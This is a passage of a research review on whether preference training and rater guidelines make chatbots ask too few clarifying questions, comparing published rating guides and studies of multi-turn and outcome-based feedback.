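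The closest thing to a before-and-after test of question-asking is in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. Shaikh and colleagues took transcripts of people giving emotional support, stopped before each of the supporter's turns, and had a language model write the turn instead. They then counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions, and acknowledgements such as "I see", all of which help people understand each other. Human supporters asked for clarification in about 3 per cent of their turns, while GPT-3.5 never did.

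To find the cause, the researchers trained a small Mistral model and tested it at ten points during training. Training on example conversations made no clear difference, but the longer the model trained on preference data, the less its clarifying questions came where a human supporter had asked one. It did not ask fewer clarifying questions overall. The share of turns containing one was 0.5 per cent before preference training and 0.9 per cent after, a difference well within the margin of error, while follow-up questions fell from 20 to 16 per cent. The preferences in this experiment came from an AI judge, not human raters.

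A second comparison used Llama models that other researchers had trained on human feedback, including HH-RLHF and Reddit votes. The three behaviours together became 7 per cent less frequent with one method of preference training and 12 per cent with another. This is the most direct, though modest, evidence that human preferences make a chatbot check its understanding less. Because the figures combine questions with acknowledgements, they don't show how many clarifying questions the training removed.

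Telling a model to ask questions does not easily solve the problem. When Shaikh and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to clarify and follow up, it went from asking follow-up questions in 11 per cent of turns to 42 per cent, above the human supporters' 28 per cent, and it still often asked them in the wrong places.

### What happens when a model answers too early

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much early answers can hurt a model's performance. They split 600 complete instructions, for tasks such as writing code or solving a word problem, into pieces. In one condition, a model received the whole instruction at once. In another, a simulated user began with the general request, such as how long Jay will take to get ready for a snowball fight, then added one fact per turn.

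Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were on average 39 per cent lower when the facts came one at a time. Splitting up the instructions did little harm by itself, since models that received all the pieces together scored 95 per cent as well as they did with the original instructions. When the facts came gradually, models often proposed a full solution too early, filled the gaps with guesses, and kept those guesses after the facts arrived. Laban and colleagues identify this as one of four causes of the drop, along with long-winded replies and too little attention to the middle of the conversation.

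A rater who judges only the first reply would never see this damage. But the study doesn't show that raters caused the habit. DeepSeek's R1, which learned mostly from tasks that a program can check, lost 39 per cent, the same as the average. R1 also had some preference training, so the comparison is imperfect, but it counts against human labels as the only explanation. Laban and colleagues also found that longer replies contained more assumptions, and raters are known to like long replies. A preference for length could therefore produce early answers even if no rater objected to questions.

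### Do recent models ask when they should?

The results from 2026 depend heavily on the setting. In plain question answering, models hardly ever ask for clarification. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions, of which 575 had more than one valid reading, such as when a television series starts, which depends on the country. Most models recognised the majority of the ambiguous questions when asked directly whether they were ambiguous. But they nearly always answered when given only the question, and even the models that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5 per cent of the time.

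Su and Cardie blame training that rewards whatever raters find helpful, though they did not test the effect of any training. Two details weaken the contrast they draw. The models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so they were worse at spotting ambiguity than the first result implies. And the models were told to answer directly, which discourages them from asking questions. The models were also old, with none newer than GPT-4.1.

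Newer models behave less uniformly when they work as agents, carrying out longer tasks with software tools. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on 100 office tasks each, all with missing information, and gave them a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43 per cent of the way through the task for GPT-5.2 and halfway through for Claude, by which point an agent may have done a lot of work based on a wrong guess.

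A model that asks more often does not necessarily ask better questions. *LHAW* (2026), which introduced this set of incomplete agent tasks, used a language model to grade the questions that agents put to a simulated user. In trials where the agent asked anything, the grader judged that GPT-5.2 asked for more than it needed 38 per cent of the time and that Gemini models asked for too little 31 per cent of the time.

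A habit shared by all raters does not easily explain these differences between companies. Differences in how each company instructs and pays its raters might, but training on agent tasks may matter more. None of the models tested is current as of December 2026. A tool for asking questions is also a cue to ask them, so the same models would probably ask less often in an ordinary chat.

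## What do the written instructions tell raters to reward?

If companies' chatbots differ in how often they ask questions, the companies' instructions to raters may be one reason. None of the six published guides compared here contains an instruction to prefer immediate answers as such, and a clarifying question can be the better reply under five of them. But the advice about questions is usually a sentence or two long, and other rules in the same guides, about how to score a reply and which requests to skip, can counteract it.

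### Six guides, 2022 to 2025

OpenAI's guide for InstructGPT came first, and at least one other team borrowed from it. The excerpt OpenAI published comes from the model's final evaluation. When OpenAI collected the training data, it gave raters a different order of priorities.

Anthropic used its guide to collect HH-RLHF, the dataset in which responses that hedge or ask questions lose most clearly. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reproduce parts of the guide in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Raters saw short instructions in a pop-up window, with a link to a longer page of advice and examples. jareddk also posted the short version on the code-sharing site GitHub, in *TRAIN AN AI ASSISTANT TO BE HELPFUL AND HONEST*.

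The non-profit LAION wrote its *Guidelines* for the volunteers of OpenAssistant, a 2023 project to build an open chatbot. These volunteers both wrote and ranked the replies. Lambert (2023) wrote *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, which is only about a page long, for raters at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models.

The two most recent guides are NVIDIA's. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) had raters score each reply from 0 to 4 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. The 2025 guide for HelpSteer3 changed the scale to 1 to 5 and also had raters compare the two replies directly.

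| Guide | Asking a question | Showing doubt | Declining | Ties and skips | What comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, final evaluation (2022) | Helpful if the instruction is too confusing | Wrong if the reply should reject a false premise | No rule in the excerpt | Raters may mark some pairs as tied | Truth and harmlessness (in training: helpfulness) |
| Anthropic (2022) | Good if it draws out useful information, bad if irrelevant | Good if "appropriately humble" | Good if the chatbot lacks the facts, better with a rough answer | Small buttons for near-ties | Helpfulness and honesty together |
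| OpenAssistant (2023) | Right whenever another reading would need a different answer | Right for unverified claims | Below a correct reply, above an incorrect one | Raters skip replies they can't check | Accuracy and helpfulness together |
| Hugging Face (2023) | No rule | No rule | No rule | No true tie; raters may skip unfamiliar topics | Whatever the rater finds more useful |
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | Sometimes the best reply | No general rule | Better than inventing facts when the task needs the internet | Two replies can get equal scores; short list of prompts to skip | No order; helpfulness is the overall score |
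| HelpSteer3 (2025) | Sometimes the best reply | Usually better if no definite answer exists | Acceptable with a good explanation | No tie; long list of prompts to skip | Overall helpfulness, then correctness |

### When a question is the better reply

OpenAI set a fairly high bar for clarifying questions. Its examples of helpful behaviour include asking for clarification when an instruction is "too confusing", and explaining what is confusing about it. "When do the clocks go back?" leaves out the country but isn't confusing. Other examples fit this request better, such as not inventing context that the user never gave and allowing for users abroad, for whom "the president" need not mean the American one. A rater who followed these examples would mark down an answer that only works in Britain, but might well rank a reply that covers both Britain and the United States above a clarifying question.

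LAION's guide sets a much lower bar for asking a clarifying question. If a request was unclear and another reading of it would need a different answer, volunteers writing replies had to ask the user to elaborate. Volunteers ranking replies had to apply the same guidelines. Only this guide, of the six, would clearly rank "Which country are you in?" above "On the last Sunday in October." But the task design discouraged such questions, because the OpenAssistant team put a progress bar under the reply box to encourage longer messages, and a clarifying question would hardly move it.

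Anthropic asked its raters to consider whether a reply was a reasonable attempt to help directly or to draw out information that would make it easier to help later in the conversation. This explicitly told raters to give a question credit for what it leads to. The same passage warns that a user with a practical request wants a concise response, and that the chatbot shouldn't prolong things with irrelevant questions. In one example, a user asks how to introduce a new dog to the family cat, and the chatbot says they sound like cute pets and asks for a description. Anthropic comments that the reply is friendly but indirect, since the chatbot doesn't need the description to start helping. This seems right, but the published examples include a bad question and no good one, so a rater who learned mainly from the examples would have learned to be suspicious of questions.

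Raters may have seen many bad questions from the model. According to Bai and colleagues, the first model in the project behaved much like a plain language model that had been given a set of sample dialogues to imitate. The file jareddk posted contains 14 such dialogues, and in five of them the assistant's first reply asks the user for information. For example, when a user asks whether it is important to add salt when making spaghetti, the assistant asks if they mean adding it to the water. A model that copies this habit will ask some unnecessary questions. If raters followed the guide and marked those questions down, that could explain much of the 53 to 47 result against questions in HH-RLHF, even if pay and time pressure had no effect.

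NVIDIA clearly endorses clarifying questions in both of its guides, but the endorsement is easy to miss. The guides let raters assume that the conversation may continue, and add in brackets that the best reply is sometimes a clarifying question instead of an attempt at the task. This remark is in a paragraph about multi-turn conversations, and neither guide describes a situation in which it applies. Wang and colleagues say that during the HelpSteer2 project they clarified several difficult cases with their vendor, including how to score helpfulness when the prompt's instructions are unclear. They don't report what they decided, and the published guide doesn't include the advice raters used for these prompts, which are the ones that matter here.

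Hugging Face's page has no advice on asking questions, although Lambert based it partly on OpenAI's guide. It does list as a fault any reply that "turns into a conversation between the AI and a Human" when the instruction didn't request one. This probably refers to a model that writes both sides of a dialogue, not one that asks clarifying questions. A language model continues text, so a poorly trained chatbot may finish its answer, then write the user's next message and answer that too. "Human", with a capital, was a common label for the user's lines in chatbot data, including Anthropic's sample dialogues. But raters may not have known this, and someone who took the sentence literally could have marked down any reply that invited an answer.

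The other fault on Lambert's list is promising to do the task without doing it. "Sure, I can write that email!" would count, and perhaps "Sure, I can write that email. Who is it for?" would too.

### "I don't know" against a made-up answer

Three of the guides directly address what a chatbot should do when it lacks the facts, and all three favour honesty. In Anthropic's example, a user asks the cost of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. Anthropic calls one reply terrible because it gives a price of $317, which the chatbot could not know. A good reply says only that the chatbot can't search the internet and so can't help. The "great" reply admits the same limits, recommends a search engine, and adds that such tickets probably cost a few hundred dollars. This reply combines a deferral with a hedge, and a rater who followed the guide would rank it first.

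LAION told its volunteers to generally rank correct replies first, replies that admit to not knowing second, and incorrect replies last. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA told raters to score a reply that declines to answer for lack of internet access above one that makes up facts.

Raters following these rules will reward an honest "I don't know" only if they can tell that the rival answer is wrong. Suppose a chatbot answers some kind of question correctly half the time. A rater who follows LAION's order and catches every error will prefer "I don't know" in 50 cases out of 100. One who catches a quarter of the errors will prefer it in only 12 or 13, while believing they have followed the rule. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed most of the errors in assertive replies, so the lower figure may be more realistic. The $317 flight is an easier case because the rater can see that the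 chatbot had no way of knowing.

Some hedges are misleading. In one of OpenAI's examples, the question is why Hillary Clinton went to jail. She never did, so the reply "It's not totally clear" would mislead, and a truthful reply has to reject the premise. Wang and colleagues give a broader rule in the HelpSteer3 guide. When a question rests on a false premise, is ambiguous or has no definite answer, raters should generally prefer the reply that addresses the problem. This rule favours hedges and some clarifying questions, but it would favour the two-country answer about the clocks just as much.

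By contrast, in the later research behind *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic told raters comparing finished models for harmlessness to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. The researchers say this instruction is why two of their models did not differ more in their harmlessness scores. If they are right, one sentence of instructions can visibly change the results. But the instruction concerned harmful requests, and the researchers used the comparisons to evaluate models, so we can infer little from it about how raters treat an honest "I don't have this year's dates."

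### Which quality comes first

OpenAI reversed its priorities between training and evaluation. Raters labelling the training data had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluation, truthfulness and harmlessness came first for most tasks. Raters were to favour the more helpful reply only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical advice.

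Anyone who reads only the published excerpt will therefore think the labels that trained InstructGPT were more cautious than they were. The evaluation rules tend to favour a deferral that is certainly honest over a fluent answer that may be wrong, while the training rules tend to favour the answer. OpenAI said it hesitated to reward refusals because a model might generalise too far and start refusing harmless requests.

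Putting helpfulness first does not have to hurt clarifying questions, since OpenAI classed them as helpful when the instruction was confusing. The effect depends on what the rater thinks "helpful" means. Anthropic mostly let raters decide, and Lambert defined it as whichever answer the rater personally finds more useful. With so little guidance, a rater who finds questions annoying will mark them down, and nothing in the Hugging Face instructions discourages this.

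NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 guide gives the lowest correctness score, 0, to replies that do not attempt the task. Read literally, that includes every clarifying question, even though the guide says elsewhere that a question is sometimes best. Raters' scores for correctness and helpfulness were also strongly correlated (0.94). Based on the averages and spreads that Wang and colleagues report, a linear fit would give a reply with 0 for correctness about 0.1 for helpfulness, compared with an average of 2.9. A rater who consistently applied the literal wording would therefore have had trouble giving a question a good score. Raters may have ignored that wording, however, and nobody has reported how they scored clarifying questions.

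For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA changed the wording to give the lowest correctness score to a reply that makes no attempt to answer "for no good reason". If the answer depends on a country the prompt doesn't name, that is a good reason, so a reply can ask for it without getting the lowest score, though each rater still decides what counts as a good reason.

The same guide gives raters a box to tick if a reply should have addressed an ambiguity in the prompt. They may tick it only if the omission makes the reply confusing or misleading, and not if the reply "follows a natural interpretation of the prompt". This limit is reasonable, because a determined reader can find a second meaning in almost any request. But what seems natural depends on the rater. Of the people who rated HelpSteer3's general prompts, 57 per cent were in the United States and 17 per cent in Britain. To most of them, "the first Sunday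 in November" would seem a natural reply to the question about the clocks, so they would have no reason to tick the box, even though British clocks go back a week earlier.

HelpSteer3's rule favouring replies that address ambiguity is also only one part of its second priority, correctness. Overall helpfulness comes first and is supposed to determine how strongly a rater prefers one reply over another. A rater who feels that the direct answer is more helpful could choose it without going on to consider correctness.

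NVIDIA also trained language models to judge replies as its raters did, and gave those models a much shorter guide. It lists accuracy, clarity, following instructions and relevance, but omits the remark about clarifying questions. The models also learned from the raters' labels, so they could still have learned to favor good questions if the labels did. If a developer gave the short guide to a judge without this training, the labels could not make up for the omission.

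### Ties and skips

The guides differ in how raters can record that they aren't sure whether a question is better than an answer.

OpenAI's evaluators could mark a tie only when two replies were about equally helpful and had different faults, and the evaluator could not tell which was more likely to do harm. Hugging Face used a slider from 1 to 8 with no midpoint, so a rater who saw a tie had to pick 4 or 5. HelpSteer3's raters had to give a slight preference to the shorter reply, but only when they thought the two were equally good. This rule happens to help questions and deferrals, because replies in that dataset average about 1,700 characters and few questions are close to that long.

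Anthropic's screen had small A and B buttons near the middle for raters who were unsure or thought the replies were about the same. Bai and colleagues then kept only comparisons with a preference stronger than the weakest available. This is a sensible way to remove noise, but it could also create a majority that wasn't there. In a hypothetical set of 100 comparisons between a reply that answers and one that asks a question, 50 raters lean each way. Of those who prefer the answer, 40 are firm because they can see all of it, while only 25 of the others are firm because they have to guess where the question would lead. After the unsure raters are dropped, the answer wins 40 of the remaining 65 comparisons, or 62 per cent.

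That example assumes that people who favour questions are less certain, which nobody seems to have measured. If they were equally certain, dropping the weak preferences would leave the split even. NVIDIA published the comparisons that averaged out to a tie, although it did not use them to train reward models, so a researcher could check whether clarifying questions are unusually common among them.

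Skipping removes a different set of comparisons. Lambert told raters who didn't know a topic to do some light research or skip the task. LAION told volunteers to leave a reply unrated if they couldn't establish whether it was accurate, and its task page, *Classifying an assistant reply*, repeats the rule. This seems reasonable, since a guess about accuracy is of little use. But the subjects a volunteer can't check are probably often obscure ones on which the chatbot is also unreliable, where a plain "I don't know" would be most valuable. If raters skip those, the data will mostly contain questions whose answers someone could find, and admitting ignorance deserves to lose those comparisons.

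### Which requests reach the raters

The instructions also determine which requests raters judge in the first place. This may matter more than anything they contain about questions.

The HelpSteer3 guide has the longest list of exclusions. Besides requests for recent facts and professional advice, raters had to skip anything that depended on today's date, an image, or a file the chatbot could not open. They would probably have to skip "When do the clocks go back this year?", because the chatbot has to know what year it is. The ban on professional advice applied whatever the user's purpose, even in requests for fiction. These exclusions remove most of the cases in which raters might have preferred a deferral. NVIDIA presumably had good reasons for them, since there is little point in comparing two models on a task neither can do, and publishing bad medical advice is risky.

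A year earlier, NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 guide kept requests that needed the internet and told raters to reward an honest refusal over an invented answer. In HelpSteer3, raters skipped these requests, so a reward model trained on that data can't learn this preference from them. It can still learn something similar from requests where the chatbot's knowledge is out of date, because raters were told not to penalise a chatbot for declining for that reason if it explained the reason correctly.

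Other guides exclude prompts that would call for a clarifying question. LAION asked volunteers not to write prompts without a clear request. Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, an undated sample from the data company that hired the writer in the Chinese feature, goes further by having raters write their own prompts, make the purpose clear, and include any context the model needs to understand the request. Raters then rank the replies by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order. If the prompt does contain all the necessary context, any clarifying question wastes the user's time, and the rater is right to rank it last.

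Real users write less thorough prompts. OpenAI took about four in five of its reward-model prompts from people using its models, and raters marked about 8 per cent of the full set as ambiguous. Suppose that raters choose the answer over a question in 90 out of 100 complete requests, and choose the question in 70 out of 100 ambiguous ones. At OpenAI's 8 per cent, they would choose the question about 15 times in 100 overall. A capable reward model could still learn when a question is worth asking, since OpenAI's 33,000 prompts would include about 2,600 ambiguous ones. If raters had written every prompt to Mercor's standard, almost none would be ambiguous. Raters would then reject the question about nine times out of ten, and the reward model would have almost no examples of requests where a question is the better response.

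In that case every label could be correct, and there would be no tilt, because users who saw how the conversations ended would agree with the raters. The chatbot would still ask too few questions when users leave out information, and paying raters by the hour or giving them more time would not fix that. This kind of selection is therefore a serious alternative to the explanation based on working conditions, at least for datasets with prompts that raters were asked to write. It explains less about HelpSteer3, where most prompts come from logs of real use and the exclusions mainly affect deferrals.

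### Do raters follow the instructions?

The best evidence, from Anthropic's project, suggests that raters follow written instructions only loosely. The pop-up told raters that "lying isn't helpful", and the longer page told them to be very suspicious of web links, because the chatbot had no internet access and often made them up. Bai and colleagues nonetheless report that raters often preferred replies with links that didn't work, though the researchers had not expected raters to do much fact-checking. A dead link takes a few seconds to test, so raters are unlikely to have done better with subtler errors.

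Anthropic's researchers, who knew best what the guide was supposed to mean, also labelled about 320 of the comparisons themselves. They agreed with the raters on about 63 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Some of the disagreement must come from pairs in which the two replies were about equally good, and the researchers suspected that the sample was poor.

This makes the penalties in HH-RLHF harder to interpret. The guide's warnings about irrelevant questions explain the small penalty for questions fairly well. They do not explain the 14-point penalty for expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question, since Anthropic had called an appropriately humble reply great. The raters may not have opened the longer page, the uncertain replies may have been poor in other ways, or the raters may have read the advice and still preferred a confident answer.

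The reward models trained on these labels did not reliably reward humility either. Bai and colleagues tested one on pairs of replies in which Anthropic researchers had already chosen the better one. It was usually right, but it made three highly confident mistakes, each time scoring a polished, misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. In the worst case, a user asks how American presidential elections work. One reply apologises for not knowing and suggests Google. The other pretends to have done a Google search and gives a detailed account with the wrong number of electors. The reward model scored the second reply much higher, although it violated Anthropic's guide both by inventing the search and by stating false facts. But the researchers had written that reply themselves, and the reward model had been trained only on chatbot text, so the unfamiliar writing may explain the error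 more than the raters' labels do.

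## What changes when raters judge a single reply and never see the next turn?

A rater who judges a single reply, as NVIDIA's raters did even in long conversations, has to guess what a clarifying question would lead to. The effect of wrong guesses depends on how often asking is the better choice.

### When is it worth asking?

Suppose a request has two readings, and 60 per cent of users mean the first while 40 per cent mean the second. A chatbot that answers the first reading satisfies 60 users in 100. A chatbot that asks which one they mean and then answers satisfies 95, since a few users will misunderstand the question or get a bad answer anyway. Even after subtracting 10 points for the nuisance of an extra turn, asking scores 85 and answering immediately scores 60.

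Three raters now compare the answer with the question without seeing the next turn. Each prefers the answer if it fits their own reading of the request, which has probability 0.6, and otherwise prefers the question. All three prefer the answer with probability 0.6³, or 0.216, and exactly two do with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority therefore picks the worse reply about 65 per cent of the time. With five raters the figure is 68 per cent, and a very large panel would almost always pick the worse reply.

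If raters saw both conversations to the end, the 60 per cent whose reading fitted the answer would still prefer it, because the question would only have got them the same thing a turn later. Hiding the next turn therefore doesn't tilt the votes in this example. But counting votes ignores how much each user stands to lose. A user with the first reading loses 15 points by being asked (10 for the extra turn and 5 for the risk that it goes wrong), while a user with the second reading loses 85 by not being asked. Showing raters the next turn is not enough unless someone also averages the outcomes over users instead of counting votes.

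A tilt appears only if some raters with the second reading pick the answer too, perhaps because the question hasn't yet given them anything.

The example gives a simple rule. Let p be the share of users with the commonest reading, s the success rate after asking, and c the cost of the extra turn. The chatbot should ask when

s − c > p

With s at 95 per cent and c at 10 points, the model should ask a clarifying question whenever fewer than 85 per cent of users share a reading. If 90 per cent of the people who ask about the clocks live in Britain, it should answer without asking.

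Under the rule, a wrong answer ends the conversation, which is often too pessimistic. A user in Chicago who reads "On the last Sunday in October" can reply "I meant in America". If that correction also takes off 10 points, answering scores 94 and beats asking, because only 40 users in 100 need the extra turn. Asking scores higher only if correcting a wrong answer takes off more than about 33 points. It sometimes does, because the user may not notice the mistake until they have missed a train, and Laban and colleagues found that models often keep their first guess even after they are given the facts.

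A reply that covers both interpretations may also score higher than the clarifying question. If it satisfies 95 users in 100 and loses 3 points for the extra text they must read, it scores 92. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) lets the chatbot ask a question, give one answer or give several. Under its reward, the best choice depends on whether asking or giving several answers can raise the expected accuracy.

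Some questions don't improve a model's accuracy. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), models had to work out which object a user was referring to. One model that asked questions was right 78.2 per cent of the time, against 79.2 per cent for a model that never asked. Its questions therefore only lowered its reward, from 0.584 to 0.486. Most of them were offers to add something to the shopping cart or to help with another matter. Another model asked questions in every ambiguous dialogue and in no clear one, and received a reward of 0.938.

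### Does seeing what comes next change a rater's mind?

In a small test reported in *Beyond Turing*, four researchers from Eskenazi, Mehri and colleagues' team (2019) scored 120 replies from 1 to 5 for how well they satisfied the other person. The replies came from a telephone service for bus times, a restaurant guide and two collections of ordinary conversation. The raters scored each reply once after seeing only the conversation up to that point, and once after also seeing the other person's next message.

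The scores given with and without the next message matched in only 46 per cent of cases. Without the next message, raters scored the reply too high in 35 per cent of cases and too low in 19 per cent. Raters also agreed with one another more when they could see the next message. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement rose from 0.36 to 0.62 for the bus service, and it also rose in the other three collections.

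Two of the published examples fit the theory about questions. One reply gave a full, relevant account of how hard a climb would be, and its score fell from 5 to 3 when the raters saw the other person change the subject. In the other example, the bus service clumsily asked a caller for more information, and the score rose from 2 to 5 when the raters saw the caller simply name a street. But Eskenazi and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations and did not report separate scores for answers and questions. They also did the rating themselves, for a method they were proposing.

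In a larger experiment, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025, *RLHS*) trained two versions of a shopping chatbot on feedback from a language model. One version learned from feedback given right after a conversation, and the other from feedback given after a simulated purchase showed whether the product met the customer's needs. Then 200 people each used one of the versions to look for a product with a particular feature, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Those who bought found out whether the product had the feature, and then everyone rated the service again.

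| Version of the chatbot | First rating (out of 5) | Rating after the outcome | Wanted to return the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Trained on feedback after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

At first, people could hardly tell the two chatbots apart. In one of the paper's examples, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback wrongly replies that two televisions have 8K resolution, while the other correctly replies that none of the options does. This is good evidence that people can overrate a confident answer until they see its consequences. It is more relevant to hedges and deferrals than to clarifying questions, because neither chatbot was tasked with finding out what the customer meant.

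### Training on double-turn labels

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, proposed a way for raters to judge a clarifying question by its result. Each rater answers the question according to their own reading of the request, sees the chatbot's next reply, and only then gives a label, called a double-turn label. Several raters do this for each request, and the winner is the reply that gets the largest share of them the answer they expected. The scheme therefore averages outcomes over readings, as the worked example requires. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins. In terms of the rule, that sets c barely above zero, so a question beats a direct answer if it helps just one more rater, even if the others find it annoying.

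Zhang, Knox and Choi used simulated users instead of human raters in their experiments. They took Google searches for which annotators had already recorded the acceptable answers, and for each answer they simulated a user who wanted it. One language model wrote that user's reply to the clarifying question, a second tried to give the answer, and a program checked whether it matched the recorded one.

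They trained three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each and tested them on 1,960 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset in which annotators marked ambiguous questions and listed an answer for each reading. Of these, 1,172 were ambiguous, with an average of 3.7 answers each. The scores below are F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a system finds more of the right answers and gives fewer wrong ones.

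| System | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, no preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, single-turn preferences | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, double-turn preferences | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Double-turn training beat the better of the other two asking systems by 4.4 to 5 points. All three systems ask a question every time, so the gain shows that the models learned to ask better questions, not when to ask them.

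Other versions of the models could choose between asking and answering. The paper reports a 3 per cent improvement over existing methods in judging when to ask. However, the Llama 2 version correctly judged whether a direct answer would do in only 61.9 per cent of cases, against 55.4 per cent for random choices. It matched the annotators' view of which questions were ambiguous 53.7 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for random choices and 59 per cent for a rival method trained specifically to make this decision.

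In the main result, the double-turn systems beat the ones that never ask by 12 to 15 points on clear questions and by 11 to 13 on ambiguous ones, which is also odd because asking should help mostly with ambiguous questions. Zhang, Knox and Choi conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer even when the request is clear. A less favorable explanation is that the simulated user had the answer and its replies hinted at it. The researchers threw out replies that contained the answer, but a reply can narrow the possibilities without stating it. A real user who asks who sang a song doesn't know the answer and so can't give such hints.

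The single-turn row doesn't test human raters either, because its labels came from Starling, a public reward model trained on AI feedback. Starling had no access to the correct answers, which the double-turn labels relied on. The 4 to 5 points therefore combine the effect of seeing the next turn with the effect of knowing what the user wanted.

Zhang, Knox and Choi say they are only speculating that single-turn labels cause chatbots to answer too readily. Their experiments show that a developer can train a chatbot to ask better questions by scoring what those questions lead to, but not that raters who see one reply at a time undervalue good questions.

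### Rewarding the whole conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, looked further ahead. For each reply the chatbot might give, a second language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reply's reward is the average score of the conversations it leads to:

reward = average of (task success − penalty for length + rating for engagement)

Task success might mean that a program passes its tests, and a language model supplies the rating for engagement.

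In one of their examples, looking ahead changes the ranking. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words, but the request leaves several choices open. One reply writes the function immediately and has it remove common words, which the user didn't ask for. The other asks what the user needs. A reward for immediate helpfulness favoured the first reply. A reward for immediate task success gave both replies zero, since the first contained the wrong code and the second contained none. When the reward counted the next two or three turns, the question scored far higher.

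They also compared rewards that differed only in whether they accounted for later turns. On document editing, the rewards that did so led to better documents in shorter and more engaging conversations. This comparison isolates the effect of seeing later turns better than the double-turn experiment does, although a language model still played the user.

The training also made the chatbot ask more needless questions. On a separate test, the original Llama model asked for clarification on 16 per cent of ambiguous questions and the trained one on 53 per cent. On clear questions, the rate rose from 10 to 28 per cent. With the point values from the worked example, asking for clarification gains 25 points when a request is ambiguous and loses 15 when it is clear. The trained model would then serve users better only if more than about 23 per cent of requests were ambiguous. Raters marked about 8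 per cent of OpenAI's InstructGPT prompts as ambiguous, and at that rate the extra questions would do more harm than good. The point values are invented, so the threshold is only an illustration.

Wu and colleagues then tested the chatbot on 201 people, who each wrote a document with an assistant over at least eight turns. Compared with the original model, the trained one raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and cut the time spent by 10.4 per cent. Users also finished faster with it than with the original model instructed to ask questions, which often asked unnecessary ones. Some users complained that the trained model made them repeat things they had already said. The study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from training the model to look ahead, because no participant used a model trained on the same tasks with immediate rewards.

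*SpeakRL* (2025) takes a more direct approach, rewarding the model for when it asks questions and what it asks. It reports more completed tasks and shorter dialogues, which is consistent with well-chosen questions.

A later study, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026), found no benefit from the usual kind of simulated user. The researchers trained copies of one small assistant with rewards for whole conversations and changed only the simulated user. In one case it was a language model instructed to play a user, as in Wu and colleagues' study. In another it was a model trained on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

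Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that same user. But when people tried it on writing tasks, they preferred it to the original assistant 50.6 per cent of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic user 58.1 per cent of the time. In all, 283 people took part.

It is hard to say why a role-playing user worked for Wu and colleagues but not for Suh and colleagues, because the assistants, rewards, training data and rating methods all differed. Wu and colleagues had people rate an assistant after several turns and again at the end, whereas Suh and colleagues had them choose between two replies at every turn. Choosing at every turn could have hidden some of the benefit of an assistant that plans ahead.

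### Chatting for several turns, choosing one reply at a time

A lot of preference data comes from conversations in which the rater writes a message, sees two replies, picks one and continues from there. Anthropic collected HH-RLHF this way, so its raters sometimes saw what happened after a clarifying question. Over time they could have learned that good questions help, or that the model's questions usually didn't.

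The HH-RLHF raters chose each reply before they saw its result, and they never found out what the rejected reply would have led to. If they chose a question, they also had to answer it, which is extra work that raters who only read finished conversations don't have. The raters behind the 53 to 47 preference against clarifying questions therefore had some reason to think about the next turn, and also some reason to avoid it.

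*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared choosing replies turn by turn with judging whole dialogues. In the first method, crowdworkers chatted with a bot for six messages each. At every turn they chose between replies from two models by answering the question, "Which next response from your partner would you prefer in a long conversation?" In the second, other workers compared complete conversations. Neither method was always best. Choosing turn by turn worked well when one model's replies clearly fitted the preceding lines better. Comparing whole conversations tended to work best when the differences emerged only after several turns, as the benefit of a question does. The conversations were small talk between invented characters, so the study did not directly test clarifying questions.

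Researchers could also ask the same person to judge both individual replies and the whole conversation. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022), people marked each reply as satisfactory or not, continued the conversation, and gave a final rating out of 5. Such data could show whether questions that annoy people at the time tend to lead to conversations they rate highly.

### Patient simulated users and expensive labels

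If simulated users answer a chatbot's questions more willingly than real people would, they make asking questions look better than it is. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators and found the simulated users too cooperative and too generous with positive feedback. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users wrote "please", "thank you" or something similar in 39 per cent of their messages, compared with 20 per cent for real users. Politeness isn't the same as patience, but a chatbot isn't penalised for asking too many questions if the user never gets irritated.

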